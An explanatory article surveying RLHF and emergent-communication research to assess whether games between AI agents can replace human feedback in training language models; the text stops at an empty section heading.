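# Whether interaction among AI agents can replace human feedback in training language models

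## What does human feedback do, and what could interaction among agents replace?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Since the first chatbots, post-training has relied on human feedback. People write example answers, or compare and rate the model's answers, and developers train the model on these examples and judgments.

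Human feedback is slow and costs money. An older idea is to do without some of it by having two agents (here, two neural networks) play a game that they can win only by communicating. The agents are rewarded when a message works, and they learn through practice. Nobody has to grade the messages, because the game's result determines the reward. Researchers first tried this with networks that had no language, and later with language models that could already use English. People contribute to the ordinary training procedure at several points, so whether interaction among agents can replace them depends on which contribution one means.

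### The usual training sequence

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; still being revised in November 2026) compares a model that has only been pretrained with one that has also been post-trained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which went through post-training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both models had the fact, but post-training taught Tülu 3 to use it to give a direct answer.

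The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which took its familiar form at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, the answers a good assistant would give, for about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote others themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

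Next came comparisons. For 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To these the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula connects that number to the contractors' choices:

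$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the one the contractor rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training lowers the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, and this loss is largest when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one. Because the loss depends only on the gap between scores, adding ten to every score doesn't change it, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scale until the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

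A reward model's score predicts what particular people would pick, but not very accurately. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with about 70%. A reward model therefore predicts a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor's choices would.

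In the last step nobody labels anything. The fine-tuned model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to raise this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\phi$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts drawn from the set $D$ and responses sampled from the model being trained, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers choose. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and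 gives the KL penalty its name. If the model has become ten times as likely as its frozen copy to give a certain response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the response loses 0.23 points of reward.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences. Enough optimisation against it produces responses that score well but that no contractor would like, which Lambert calls over-optimization. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on several public benchmarks. This stage therefore used human writing, even though it used no human labels.

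The method became famous because contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate. According to the paper, these preferences were mostly those of its labelers and researchers. The labelers had not written the customers' prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted, so the reward in RLHF is based on a third party's opinion of whether a response would serve the reader well.

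Some of this machinery has since become optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can pursue the same penalised objective without a reward model by training directly on the comparisons. Developers now also use other kinds of post-training alongside RLHF, including reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, where many have dropped the KL penalty. Other models also write much of what contractors used to write. Tülu 3's first stage used about a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. He still finds that human data "has not been completely replaced", and as a rule of thumb he treats human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased and AI labels as consistent but biased. Games between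 agents would therefore have to compete with these cheaper AI labels as well as with human labels.

### One round of a referential game

In a signalling game a speaker sees some state of the world and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both gain if the action fits the state. A referential game is a signalling game in which the listener's action is to pick the speaker's target from a set of candidates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built one from photographs of 463 everyday things such as cats, apples and cars. A round goes like this:

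1. The program draws two things at random, takes a photograph of each, and marks one photograph as the target.
2. The speaker receives both photographs and the information about which one is the target.
3. The speaker sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100. At the start of training the symbols mean nothing.
4. The listener receives the symbol and the two photographs in random order, so a symbol for "the one on the left" would be useless. It points at one of them.
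5. If it points at the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

In one of many variants, used in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the speaker has access only to the target, so it cannot tailor its message to rule out the wrong candidates. Both papers count communication as successful when the listener identifies the target.

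Training the speaker runs into a technical obstacle. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the outcome, but a message made of discrete symbols has no tiny changes. The speaker sent symbol 17 or it did not. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, name two usual ways round this. One is Gumbel-Softmax, a smoothed version of the sampling step. The other is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which needs only the message and the reward it earned:

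$$\theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\log\pi_{\theta_S}(m\mid s)$$

Here $\theta_S$ are the speaker's parameters, $s$ is what the speaker saw, $m$ is the message it sent, and $\pi_{\theta_S}(m\mid s)$ is the probability it gave to that message. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_S}\log\pi_{\theta_S}(m\mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $m$ more likely given $s$. The step size is $\alpha$, the reward is $R$, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. A speaker that has been winning 60% of its rounds, with $b=0.6$, takes a step of weight 0.4 towards a message that worked and 0.6 away from one that failed. The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

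Papers differ in how they reward the agents. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the reward is 1 or 0, so the speaker learns nothing from a failed round. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) subtracts 0.1 for a wrong pick. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), in which agents name colours to each other, uses a graded reward, the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the right colour. The speaker can therefore earn more by making the listener surer of the right colour, even when the listener would have chosen it anyway.

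None of these rewards determines which symbol should go with which thing. If the agents have two symbols, A and B, for a cat and a car, they win every round whether A means cat and B means car or the reverse. Lazaridou and colleagues note from game theory that such games also have stable outcomes in which the language is vague or there is no language at all. A high score shows that this listener could use these messages, but another listener, such as a human, might not understand them.

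As in RLHF, the model samples an output, receives one number for it, and becomes more or less likely to produce that output again. Lambert also lists REINFORCE among the algorithms for RLHF. A developer can replace the reward model's score $r_\theta(x,y)$ in the penalised objective above with the listener's success and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. This swap is easy, but it does not remove all human influence, because the formula still includes $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, a model trained on people's writing and demonstrations.

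### From Lewis to the neural agents of 2016

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention* as an example of a coordination problem, in which people do well if their choices match and a convention can settle which choices they make. Game theorists later studied such exchanges under the name "cheap talk", and researchers in language evolution simulated them. Boldt and Mortensen describe a 1991 simulation by Werner and Dyer in which artificial females use discrete signals to guide artificial males towards them, while a genetic algorithm selects the networks that control the animals. Such work was meant to explain how communication could have arisen, and nobody expected people to talk with the simulated animals.

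That changed with deep learning. In 2016 two groups, led by Jakob Foerster and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, showed that neural networks can develop a way to communicate in a game without a predefined code. Lazaridou and colleagues published the photograph game that December, with the practical aim of building machines that can converse with people. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, dates the field's upsurge to 2016–2018.

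Lazaridou and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring games to text. The first was scale. Earlier projects had involved a person at every step of learning, whereas people can join a game between agents but "do not need to be there all the time". The second was that a model trained on recorded conversations learns which words follow which, but not that people use words to get things done.

Part of the second argument has weakened. Peters and colleagues still argued for the field partly by pointing to the weak reasoning and shallow understanding of models that learn from text alone. Since then, as Lambert recounts, developers have used reinforcement learning on checkable answers to turn models pretrained on text into reasoning models and coding agents. Neither fluency nor reasoning turned out to require interaction between agents. The point about function holds up better, because pretraining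 rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote next and never rewards it for being understood.

### What people supply

People contribute to the InstructGPT procedure in four ways, and the photograph game handles each differently. The game has a plain version and a mixed version, in which the speaker spent half its training steps learning the ordinary names of objects.

| Contribution | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Photograph game (Lazaridou and colleagues) |
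|---|---|---|
| Text to learn from | GPT-3's pretraining data | None |
| Demonstrations | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | None in the plain game; 100 object names in the mixed version |
| Judgements of quality | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | None; the listener's success takes their place |
| Final test | Contractors' preferences on new prompts | Crowdworkers guess the target from the speaker's word |

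The last two rows describe separate jobs, although the same contractors did both for InstructGPT. In the game, the two agents communicated perfectly after mixed training, even though most of the photographs showed none of the objects whose names the speaker had learned. The researchers then showed people each pair of photographs with the speaker's word. People found the target in 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The gap has not closed with better models. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports a speaker that did about as well as its rivals with a machine listener but fell behind them when people had to find the object. Agents can replace human judgement as a source of reward, but so far only tests with people can show whether people understand the result.

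A playing partner also differs from the other substitutes for human judgement. An AI judge scores a response from outside, often using written principles. An automatic check compares a mathematical answer with a known result, so it would pass a correct solution that nobody could follow. A partner lacks something the speaker knows and has to act on the message, so the reward depends on the partner understanding it. Since no one else has to understand it, the model's English can drift towards whatever that partner happens to respond to.

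### Three claims of different strength

"Interaction can replace human feedback" can mean at least three things.

1. The strong claim: interaction replaces human text altogether. Agents start with no language and end with one that is of use to people.
2. The middle claim: interaction replaces human labels after pretraining. The model learns language from human text, and success with a partner then does the work of demonstrations and comparisons.
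3. The weak claim: interaction supplements human text and labels. People still provide both, and play adds something that they do not.

The strong claim is the hardest to test cleanly. The photograph game's agents were supposed to start with no prior knowledge, but they received their photographs through an image-recognition network that others had already trained. In some runs the input was that network's scores for a thousand categories that people had drawn up, so human concepts shaped what the agents received before they exchanged any messages. The game itself also gives reason for doubt, because it rewards any code that works equally, whether or not it is human-like. Peters and colleagues, who are sympathetic to this line of research, accept that encouraging agents to communicate does not by itself produce a language with the traits of a natural one.

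There is at least one clean, small-scale example supporting the middle claim. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) had pretrained models describe images to a listener over repeated rounds, rewarding them for the listener's success and penalizing them for each word. The models came to shorten their descriptions into conventions, as people do with a regular partner, without having seen demonstrations of people doing this. Human listeners could follow the conventions and responded faster. But describing a picture briefly is one skill, and it suits a game because there is a specific image for the listener to identify. Nearly 46% of the requests in InstructGPT's comparison data asked for open-ended writing and another 11% for brainstorming. If someone wants a story about a bear who goes to the beach, it is not obvious what a listener would have to identify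 for the story to count as a success. InstructGPT's contractors also marked answers that were violent or gave harmful advice, and a reward for being understood would not discourage harmful advice that is clear. To support the middle claim, someone would have to find games that train models for open-ended requests and avoiding harm, or show that skill from narrow games carries over to them.

Some researchers have held the weak claim from the beginning. Lazaridou and colleagues modelled their mixed training on AlphaGo, the Go program that learned both from a large set of human games and by playing itself. In the 2021 meta-learning paper, agents train on a natural-language dataset alongside the game, and in *NeLLCom-Lex*, agents learn human colour words before they start to play. The comparison with Go makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the rules of Go determine who has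 won, whereas two agents can win a referential game in a language of their own. A good result from mixed training shows that the games helped only if the same agent does worse when trained on the same human data without them.

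## Do agents that start without a language invent one that people understand?

The strong claim holds only if agents that start without a language end up with one that people can use. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, similarly describes the general objective of emergent communication research as an artificial language that evolves to resemble human language. Agents do invent codes that usually work, but a great many codes work equally well and earn the same reward.

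### Counting the codes

Take a signalling game with $n$ equally common states, $n$ signals and $n$ acts, where each state has one right act. In a perfect code every state has its own signal, and the listener reads each signal as the speaker meant it. The speaker can pair the first state with any of $n$ signals, the second with any of the $n-1$ that remain, and so on, which gives $n! = n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times 1$ perfect codes. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) sets out the smallest case, with two states and two codes. Three states already allow six. Suppose that people use A for a cat, B for a car and C for an apple:

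| Cat | Car | Apple | Trained listener gets right | Listener using the human code gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A | C | B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C | B | A | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| B | A | C | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| B | C | A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| C | A | B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The reward does not favour the top row. Across the six codes, a listener who knows only the human code gets 6 of 18 cases right, the same one third expected from guessing.

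The result holds for any $n$. A random code agrees with the human one on a given state in $(n-1)!$ of the $n!$ cases, so the probability of agreement is $1/n$. Adding this up over $n$ states gives one agreement on average (mathematicians say that a random permutation has one fixed point on average), and the expected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(n-1)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n}$$

There are about $9\times10^{157}$ perfect codes for a hundred objects, and a person listening to one chosen at random could expect to identify the right object 1% of the time.

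Real agents don't draw their codes at random. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* describes a simple form of learning using urns. The speaker has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for messages, and the listener has an urn for each message, filled with balls that stand for acts. Both draw a ball, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind it drew. If each urn starts with one ball of each of two kinds, one success raises the chance of repeating that message in that state from one half to two thirds, so early accidents grow into conventions. According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), the philosopher Brian Skyrms held that meaning arises when agents settle in this way on one of several possible systems. Factors other than reward, such as the design of the networks or the things they communicate about, can also influence which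 system they settle on. Experiments are needed to find out whether such factors lead agents towards human meanings.

Agents may also fail to settle on any shared code. In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the speaker's signals have no connection with the state and the listener ignores them. Neither gains by changing alone, because the listener would ignore an informative signal, and paying attention to uninformative ones doesn't help. With three equally common states, both go on winning a third of the time. This equilibrium is easy to leave, because the speaker loses nothing by favouring one signal for cats, and once it does, the listener gains by noticing. Agents that try things at random usually get out of it. They don't always reach a perfect code, though, and *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) treats the question of which equilibrium they are most likely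 to reach as a separate problem.

### The first neural codes

Lazaridou and colleagues compared two speaker designs in the plain version of their photograph game, where the speaker learned no object names. One had a built-in tendency to compare the two photographs feature by feature, and the other was a generic network. Pairs with either design won at least 99% of their rounds, but the comparing speaker used up to 58 of its 100 symbols while the generic speaker used two.

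The researchers checked whether these codes matched human categories. They grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker most often used for them, then counted how many objects belonged to their group's most common category, out of 20 categories such as weapons and mammals. In the best code, 46% did, compared with 19% if the same symbols were assigned at random. The two-symbol code roughly separated living from non-living things. The agents could not have won 99% of rounds with that division alone, since many pairs contain two animals or two tools, so each symbol probably meant something like "the more animal-like of these two".

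Analysts could thus partly describe these codes, but the researchers did not test them on people. The 68% success rate with human listeners came from the mixed version, in which the speaker also learned English names. The speaker chose "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, and all ten people picked the right image. The names singled out one of the many equivalent codes, which the reward could not do. An earlier pilot study, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), had anticipated that agents would need such a link to natural language. It cited Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" experiment, in which two robots left to themselves had developed a language that bore little resemblance to human language.

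Other groups reported at the time that their agents had invented codes people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined how much of that interpretability came from the set-up. Its world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent saw an object, and a questioning agent had to find out two of its attributes. They exchanged single symbols over two rounds of question and answer. Both received a reward of 1 if the questioner named both attributes correctly and −10 otherwise. The researchers kept a fifth of the objects out of training to test whether the agents could talk about new combinations.

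| Symbols for questions / answers | Answerer's memory | Right on new objects | The code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Kept | 25.6% | Each pair of answers names a whole object |
| 3 / 12 | Kept | 38.5% | An answer's meaning depends on the round and the task |
| 3 / 4 | Wiped after each round | 74.4% | Each answer names one value of the attribute in question |

The agents scored 100% on the objects they had trained on under all three conditions. With plenty of symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a codebook in which both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough to give each of the three attributes and twelve values its own symbol, the agents still found another scheme. A compositional code, in which the meaning of a message is built from the meanings of its parts, appeared only when the researchers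 cut the answer symbols to four and wiped the answerer's memory. Such a code was always among the best strategies, but the agents didn't need it until the restrictions removed the alternatives.

Kottur and colleagues could write this last code as a small table in which X means "what colour?" and the reply 1 means blue. A person with the table could presumably play, though no one did. Without the table, the counting argument applies again, this time to words. There are $3!$ ways to assign the question symbols and $4!$ ways to assign the answers for each of the three attributes, which makes $6\times24^3=82{,}944$ equally good dictionaries. That is far fewer than the $64!$ (about $10^{89}$) ways to name 64 whole objects, but only one of the dictionaries matches English.

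### Long words for common things

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents would develop the same pattern. The speaker received one of 1,000 abstract inputs and sent a message of up to 30 symbols, from which the listener had to identify the input. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often, roughly as word frequencies fall off in real text.

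The agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages, the opposite of what people do. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, about as many as the languages in the comparison have, their messages averaged 29.4 symbols. The thousand most common English words average 3.7 letters when weighted by frequency, and the shortest possible code for this game averages 2.3 symbols. Many of the agents' messages repeated one symbol over and over.

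To find the cause, the researchers looked at networks before training. Untrained speakers did not favor long messages, but untrained listeners responded more distinctly to the long messages of the invented code than to shorter ones. This made the long messages easier to tell apart, and the speaker was not penalized for using them. Human words were among the harder inputs for the listeners. So something besides reward did affect which code emerged, but it was a quirk of the listener network that made a code resembling human language less likely.

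A cost on length fixed this particular fault. The researchers changed the quantity that training minimises from the listener's error $\mathcal{L}$ to

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,|m|$$

where $|m|$ is the length of the message and $\alpha$ sets the price of a symbol. At $\alpha=0.5$ the average fell to 7.2 symbols, and common inputs now had the shorter messages. Fewer runs succeeded, however, and with a high enough price the agents never learned to communicate. Chaabouni and colleagues could describe the lengths and repetitions of the messages, but had no human listeners.

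### Structure, scale and population size

Researchers often use a single number, topographic similarity, to judge whether an invented code is compositional. It captures whether similar things get similar messages:

$$\mathrm{TopSim}=\rho\big(d_X(x_i,x_j),\;d_M(m_i,m_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $d_X$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_M$ is the distance between their messages, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the two distances agree in ranking the pairs. A common choice for $d_M$ is edit distance, the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. If a red square is "4 2", a red circle "4 3" and a blue triangle "1 1", then the two red things are one edit apart and each is two edits from the triangle. A code like this scores close to 1, and one that gives objects unrelated numbers scores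 close to 0. The score does not depend on what the symbols mean to people. Swapping the symbols 4 and 1 throughout leaves every edit distance unchanged, so all the relabelled dictionaries get the same score.

Topographic similarity may not even track how well a code extends to new things. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) moved the game to 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet and 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces, with up to 1,024 candidates per round. The correlation between topographic similarity and success on new images was only 0.09 for ImageNet and 0.08 for the faces, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest three explanations. Agents may build messages from features that nobody labelled, such as the shape of a forehead. The measure may also use the wrong distances, or wrongly treat the relation between them as simple.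 And with $20^{10}$ possible messages, agents can use synonyms, so messages with the same meaning may be far apart. A different test, which trains new listeners on the finished code and measures how well they do at other tasks, predicted success much better, with correlations above 0.9.

Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, report a re-analysis by Conklin and Smith of earlier experiments. After accounting for synonyms, Conklin and Smith found that compositional structure appears reliably and helps agents with new inputs. Some of the early pessimism about structure was therefore due to faulty measurement. The finding does not show whether people could understand the codes.

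Training with more candidate images improved accuracy. When choosing among 1,024 images, pairs trained with 64 candidates picked the right one 87% of the time, and pairs trained with 1,024 did so 96% of the time. Training on the harder game was unstable until the researchers added a KL term, which kept the speaker close to a running average of its own earlier versions. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this term did not keep the speaker close to a model trained on human text.

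Larger populations helped little. Fifty pairs that mixed partners did no better than the best of ten pairs trained separately, on either image collection, though results improved somewhat when weaker speakers imitated stronger ones. The codes also transferred poorly to other kinds of images. When pairs trained on ImageNet were tested on faces without further training, average success fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by a quarter of a percentage point scored 28% and 68% on the faces. All the listeners were neural networks, so these tests didn't measure whether people could understand the codes.

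### Newer codes, and a translator

Later work has used richer environments. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) put two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items of different value. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and they won if they both picked up the more valuable item at the same time. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols.

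A pair of agents that had trained together won 98.7% of games, but an agent playing with a copy of itself won 6.5%. Two-way talk needs a code for each direction, and the reward does not require the two codes to match, so each agent had learned to understand its partner's code but not its own. Success with a copy rose to 94% when three agents trained together, and to 97% when the two agents also practised with copies of themselves. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 3,500 recorded message sequences and the true answers, recovered the items' values and positions more often than chance. In a variant where the items appeared at different times, it also recovered when they had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about the items, but an analyst had to know the answers already to show this, and no people played the game.

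In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2025) came much closer to a code in which each word has one clear meaning. Their method, composition through decomposition, first shows the speaker several targets that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, so the only useful message is "blue". The speaker stores what it learns in a codebook, a fixed list of code words. It then combines entries to describe things such as blue triangles. On a set of synthetic objects with five attributes each, success reached 100%, compared with 25% for agents that skipped the first step. On pictures of coloured shapes, each of the 17 codebook entries matched exactly one of the 17 human concepts. Results were weaker on photographs of real scenes.

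Much of this match comes from the researchers' choices. They decided which objects share a concept, gave the agents as many code words as there were concepts, and made each message as long as the matching English phrase. When the first step used one target instead of two, the structure almost vanished. The result shows that agents can adopt human concepts when someone sorts the training examples by those concepts. An analyst can read the code from a list, but Carmeli and colleagues measured the match statistically and did not use human listeners.

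If agents don't use English, software might be able to translate their messages. In 2025, Levy, Paradise and colleagues attempted this in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, without any examples of messages paired with their English meanings. Agents played a referential game with photographs, and the researchers recorded their messages, each made of six symbols. They took a translation model pretrained on English and trained it further on the messages and, separately, on human captions of photographs from the same collection. The model learned by translating back and forth between the two and by repairing damaged sentences. This can work in principle because things such as giraffes and kitchens differ in how often they appear and in what appears with them, and such patterns in the messages can be matched with those in English. The counting argument leaves out these differences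 because it treats states as interchangeable.

The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how far the wording overlaps with reference captions. Translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07, and Chinese captions put through the same procedure, with less data, scored 5.65. On a second measure, which compares a text with the image itself, the best translations scored 0.19, translations of untrained agents' messages 0.15 and real captions 0.29. The best translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents and the real captions. The translations tended to get the main subject right but add things that weren't in the image, such as a computer mouse. Levy and colleagues also found that translation quality on the same images was uncorrelated between codes that developed from different random starts, which they read as a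 sign that each game had produced its own language. The study did not test whether people could pick out the right photograph from the English translations.

### Would the right pressures make the codes human?

Galke and Raviv argue that invented codes looked unlike human language because the agents lacked pressures that shape human speech, and that most of the differences shrink when researchers add those pressures. Penalizing long messages leads agents to use short words for common things. The most reliable way to get compositional structure is to reset some of the networks from time to time, so that new learners must pick up the code. Larger groups develop more structured codes, as human groups do, if each agent both speaks and listens, and to some extent if the agents learn at different speeds. Limited memory also prevents people from keeping a separate code for every partner, while networks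 can easily do so.

The experiments support much of this. The length penalty worked, the loss of memory helped produce Kottur's compositional code, and adding a third forager led the agents to understand their own codes as well as their partners'. The results for richer worlds were more mixed. Harder games improved success on new photographs, but the codes still failed on faces.

But all these pressures act on a code's form, which stays the same when its messages are given different meanings. A perfectly efficient code with the 2019 alphabet has 39 messages of a single symbol (plus the end marker), which can be assigned to 39 common things in $39!$ ways. New learners favour codes that are easy to learn, and a large group favours a code its members share, but neither pressure favours English unless one of the members already speaks it. When these experiments produced English words, people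 had supplied object names or captions, and when a code closely matched human concepts, people had sorted the examples. In a 2020 experiment, people listening to a code invented from scratch scored at chance, as we would expect for an arbitrary code.

The pressures can make a code easier for people to learn. Galke and Raviv cite experiments in which adults learned artificial languages faster, and extended them better to new meanings, when the languages were more compositional. Someone joining Kottur's game would have to learn 15 meanings if the code were compositional and 64 if it named each whole object separately. Even 15 is a burden when an assistant has to talk with millions of people, and using English avoids it.

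## Does an invented language help a model learn a human one?

An invented code could serve as an early stage in training, so that a model later needs fewer human examples to learn English. Researchers have tried this both by training the agents that invented the code on human examples and by training a new model on the agents' messages before human text. A later proposal starts with a model that already has human language and uses the game to improve it.

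### Playing first or learning from people first

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, compared different orders of two kinds of training. One was imitation of examples in a target language, and the other was self-play, in which agents in training play a game with each other and learn from the reward. They call any mix of the two "supervised self-play". They wanted to train a listener to understand speakers of the target language after as few examples as possible.

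The experiments used two games. In the object game, each of the million possible objects has six properties with ten possible values each. The speaker describes an object using six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the listener must reconstruct all six properties. The target language is artificial and perfectly regular, with one word for each value. A learner who knew this could work out the whole dictionary from 14 well-chosen examples. In the image game, the listener picks one photograph out of ten, and the target language is English, taken from human captions cut down to a vocabulary of 100 words.

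| Schedule | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Play, then examples | Self-play until the agents succeed, then examples of the target language |
| Examples, then play | The reverse |
| Random mix | At each step, chance decides between an example and a round of play |
| Alternation | Examples until progress stops, then blocks of play and blocks of examples in turn |
| Alternation, frozen speaker | The same, but the speaker stops learning after the first examples |
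| Alternation, speaker frozen at random | The same, but chance decides when the speaker learns |

The researchers also tried giving the agents some of the examples early and holding back the rest until the end. In both games, providing all the examples before any self-play worked best. With that schedule, the agents needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy in the object game and scored highest in the image game for a fixed total of 10,000 examples. In the object game, self-play did not help until the agents had seen 17 examples.

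Lowe and colleagues give three explanations. First, agents starting from nothing may never find a shared code, and examples give them a starting point. Second, the codes they do find usually differ from the target, as expected when many codes work equally well. Third, later examples don't properly correct a code the agents already use.

A small example shows how the repair fails. Suppose people say A for a cat, B for a car and C for an apple, while the agents have settled on B for a cat, A for a car and C for an apple. A human example then teaches the listener that A means cat. This corrects A but not B, so the listener has two words for a cat and none for a car. If the human example comes before self-play, the listener first learns that A means cat, and self-play then pushes B and C towards the car and the apple. The researchers saw both patterns in a version of the object game with a single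 property and ten words.

Self-play after training on human examples gives every meaning a word, but not necessarily the human one. If people have taught four words out of ten and the other six have no structure that hints at their meanings, self-play will get only one of the six right on average, by chance. The listener then understands five words out of ten, compared with 4.6 if it had guessed each unknown word among all ten meanings. People still have to teach most of the missing human words.

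Lowe and colleagues tested whether codes with the right structure, which better games might produce, would be more useful. They skipped the games and wrote a program that generated languages as regular as the target, differing from it only in which word meant what and in the order of the properties. One student network learned from 50 sets of agents that used such languages, and then from examples of the target. It needed about three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as a student whose 50 teachers had learned from examples before playing.

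This result is stronger evidence against the usual way of learning from invented languages than against the languages themselves. In principle, a learner could infer that every language had one word per value, then use the examples only to learn which word goes with which value. Ordinary fine-tuning instead adjusts whatever mapping the network already has. Lowe and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods as a possible remedy.

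### Self-play as a regulariser

Training that starts with examples still needs them after self-play begins. In the image game, examples followed by self-play alone did much worse than the other schedules that began with examples. When blocks of self-play and captions alternated, the listener's accuracy on English usually fell after a block of self-play and recovered after the next block of captions. Over the whole run, it still rose above what captions alone achieved, both with 1,000 captions and with 10,000.

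Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as a regulariser, an extra requirement during training that keeps a network from fitting its examples in a way that works badly on new cases. Many different networks can fit 1,000 captions, but fewer can also win the game. English speakers can win it too, so requiring agents to win rules out wrong solutions without ruling out English. Each block of self-play moves the agents away from fitting the captions, and the next block of caption training brings them back to a solution that better satisfies both requirements.

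Even so, many solutions pass both tests. Fifty pairs of agents that differed only in their random starting points often gave different answers for the same image. Training one student on all fifty pairs improved accuracy further, and a majority vote among the fifty did better still. Freezing the speaker some of the time helped slightly. The other differences between alternating schedules were small, and the researchers weren't sure the ranking would hold elsewhere. The agents were small networks with no pretraining on general text. Within those limits, the experiments support the weak claim that play adds something to human examples.

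### Invented text as practice material

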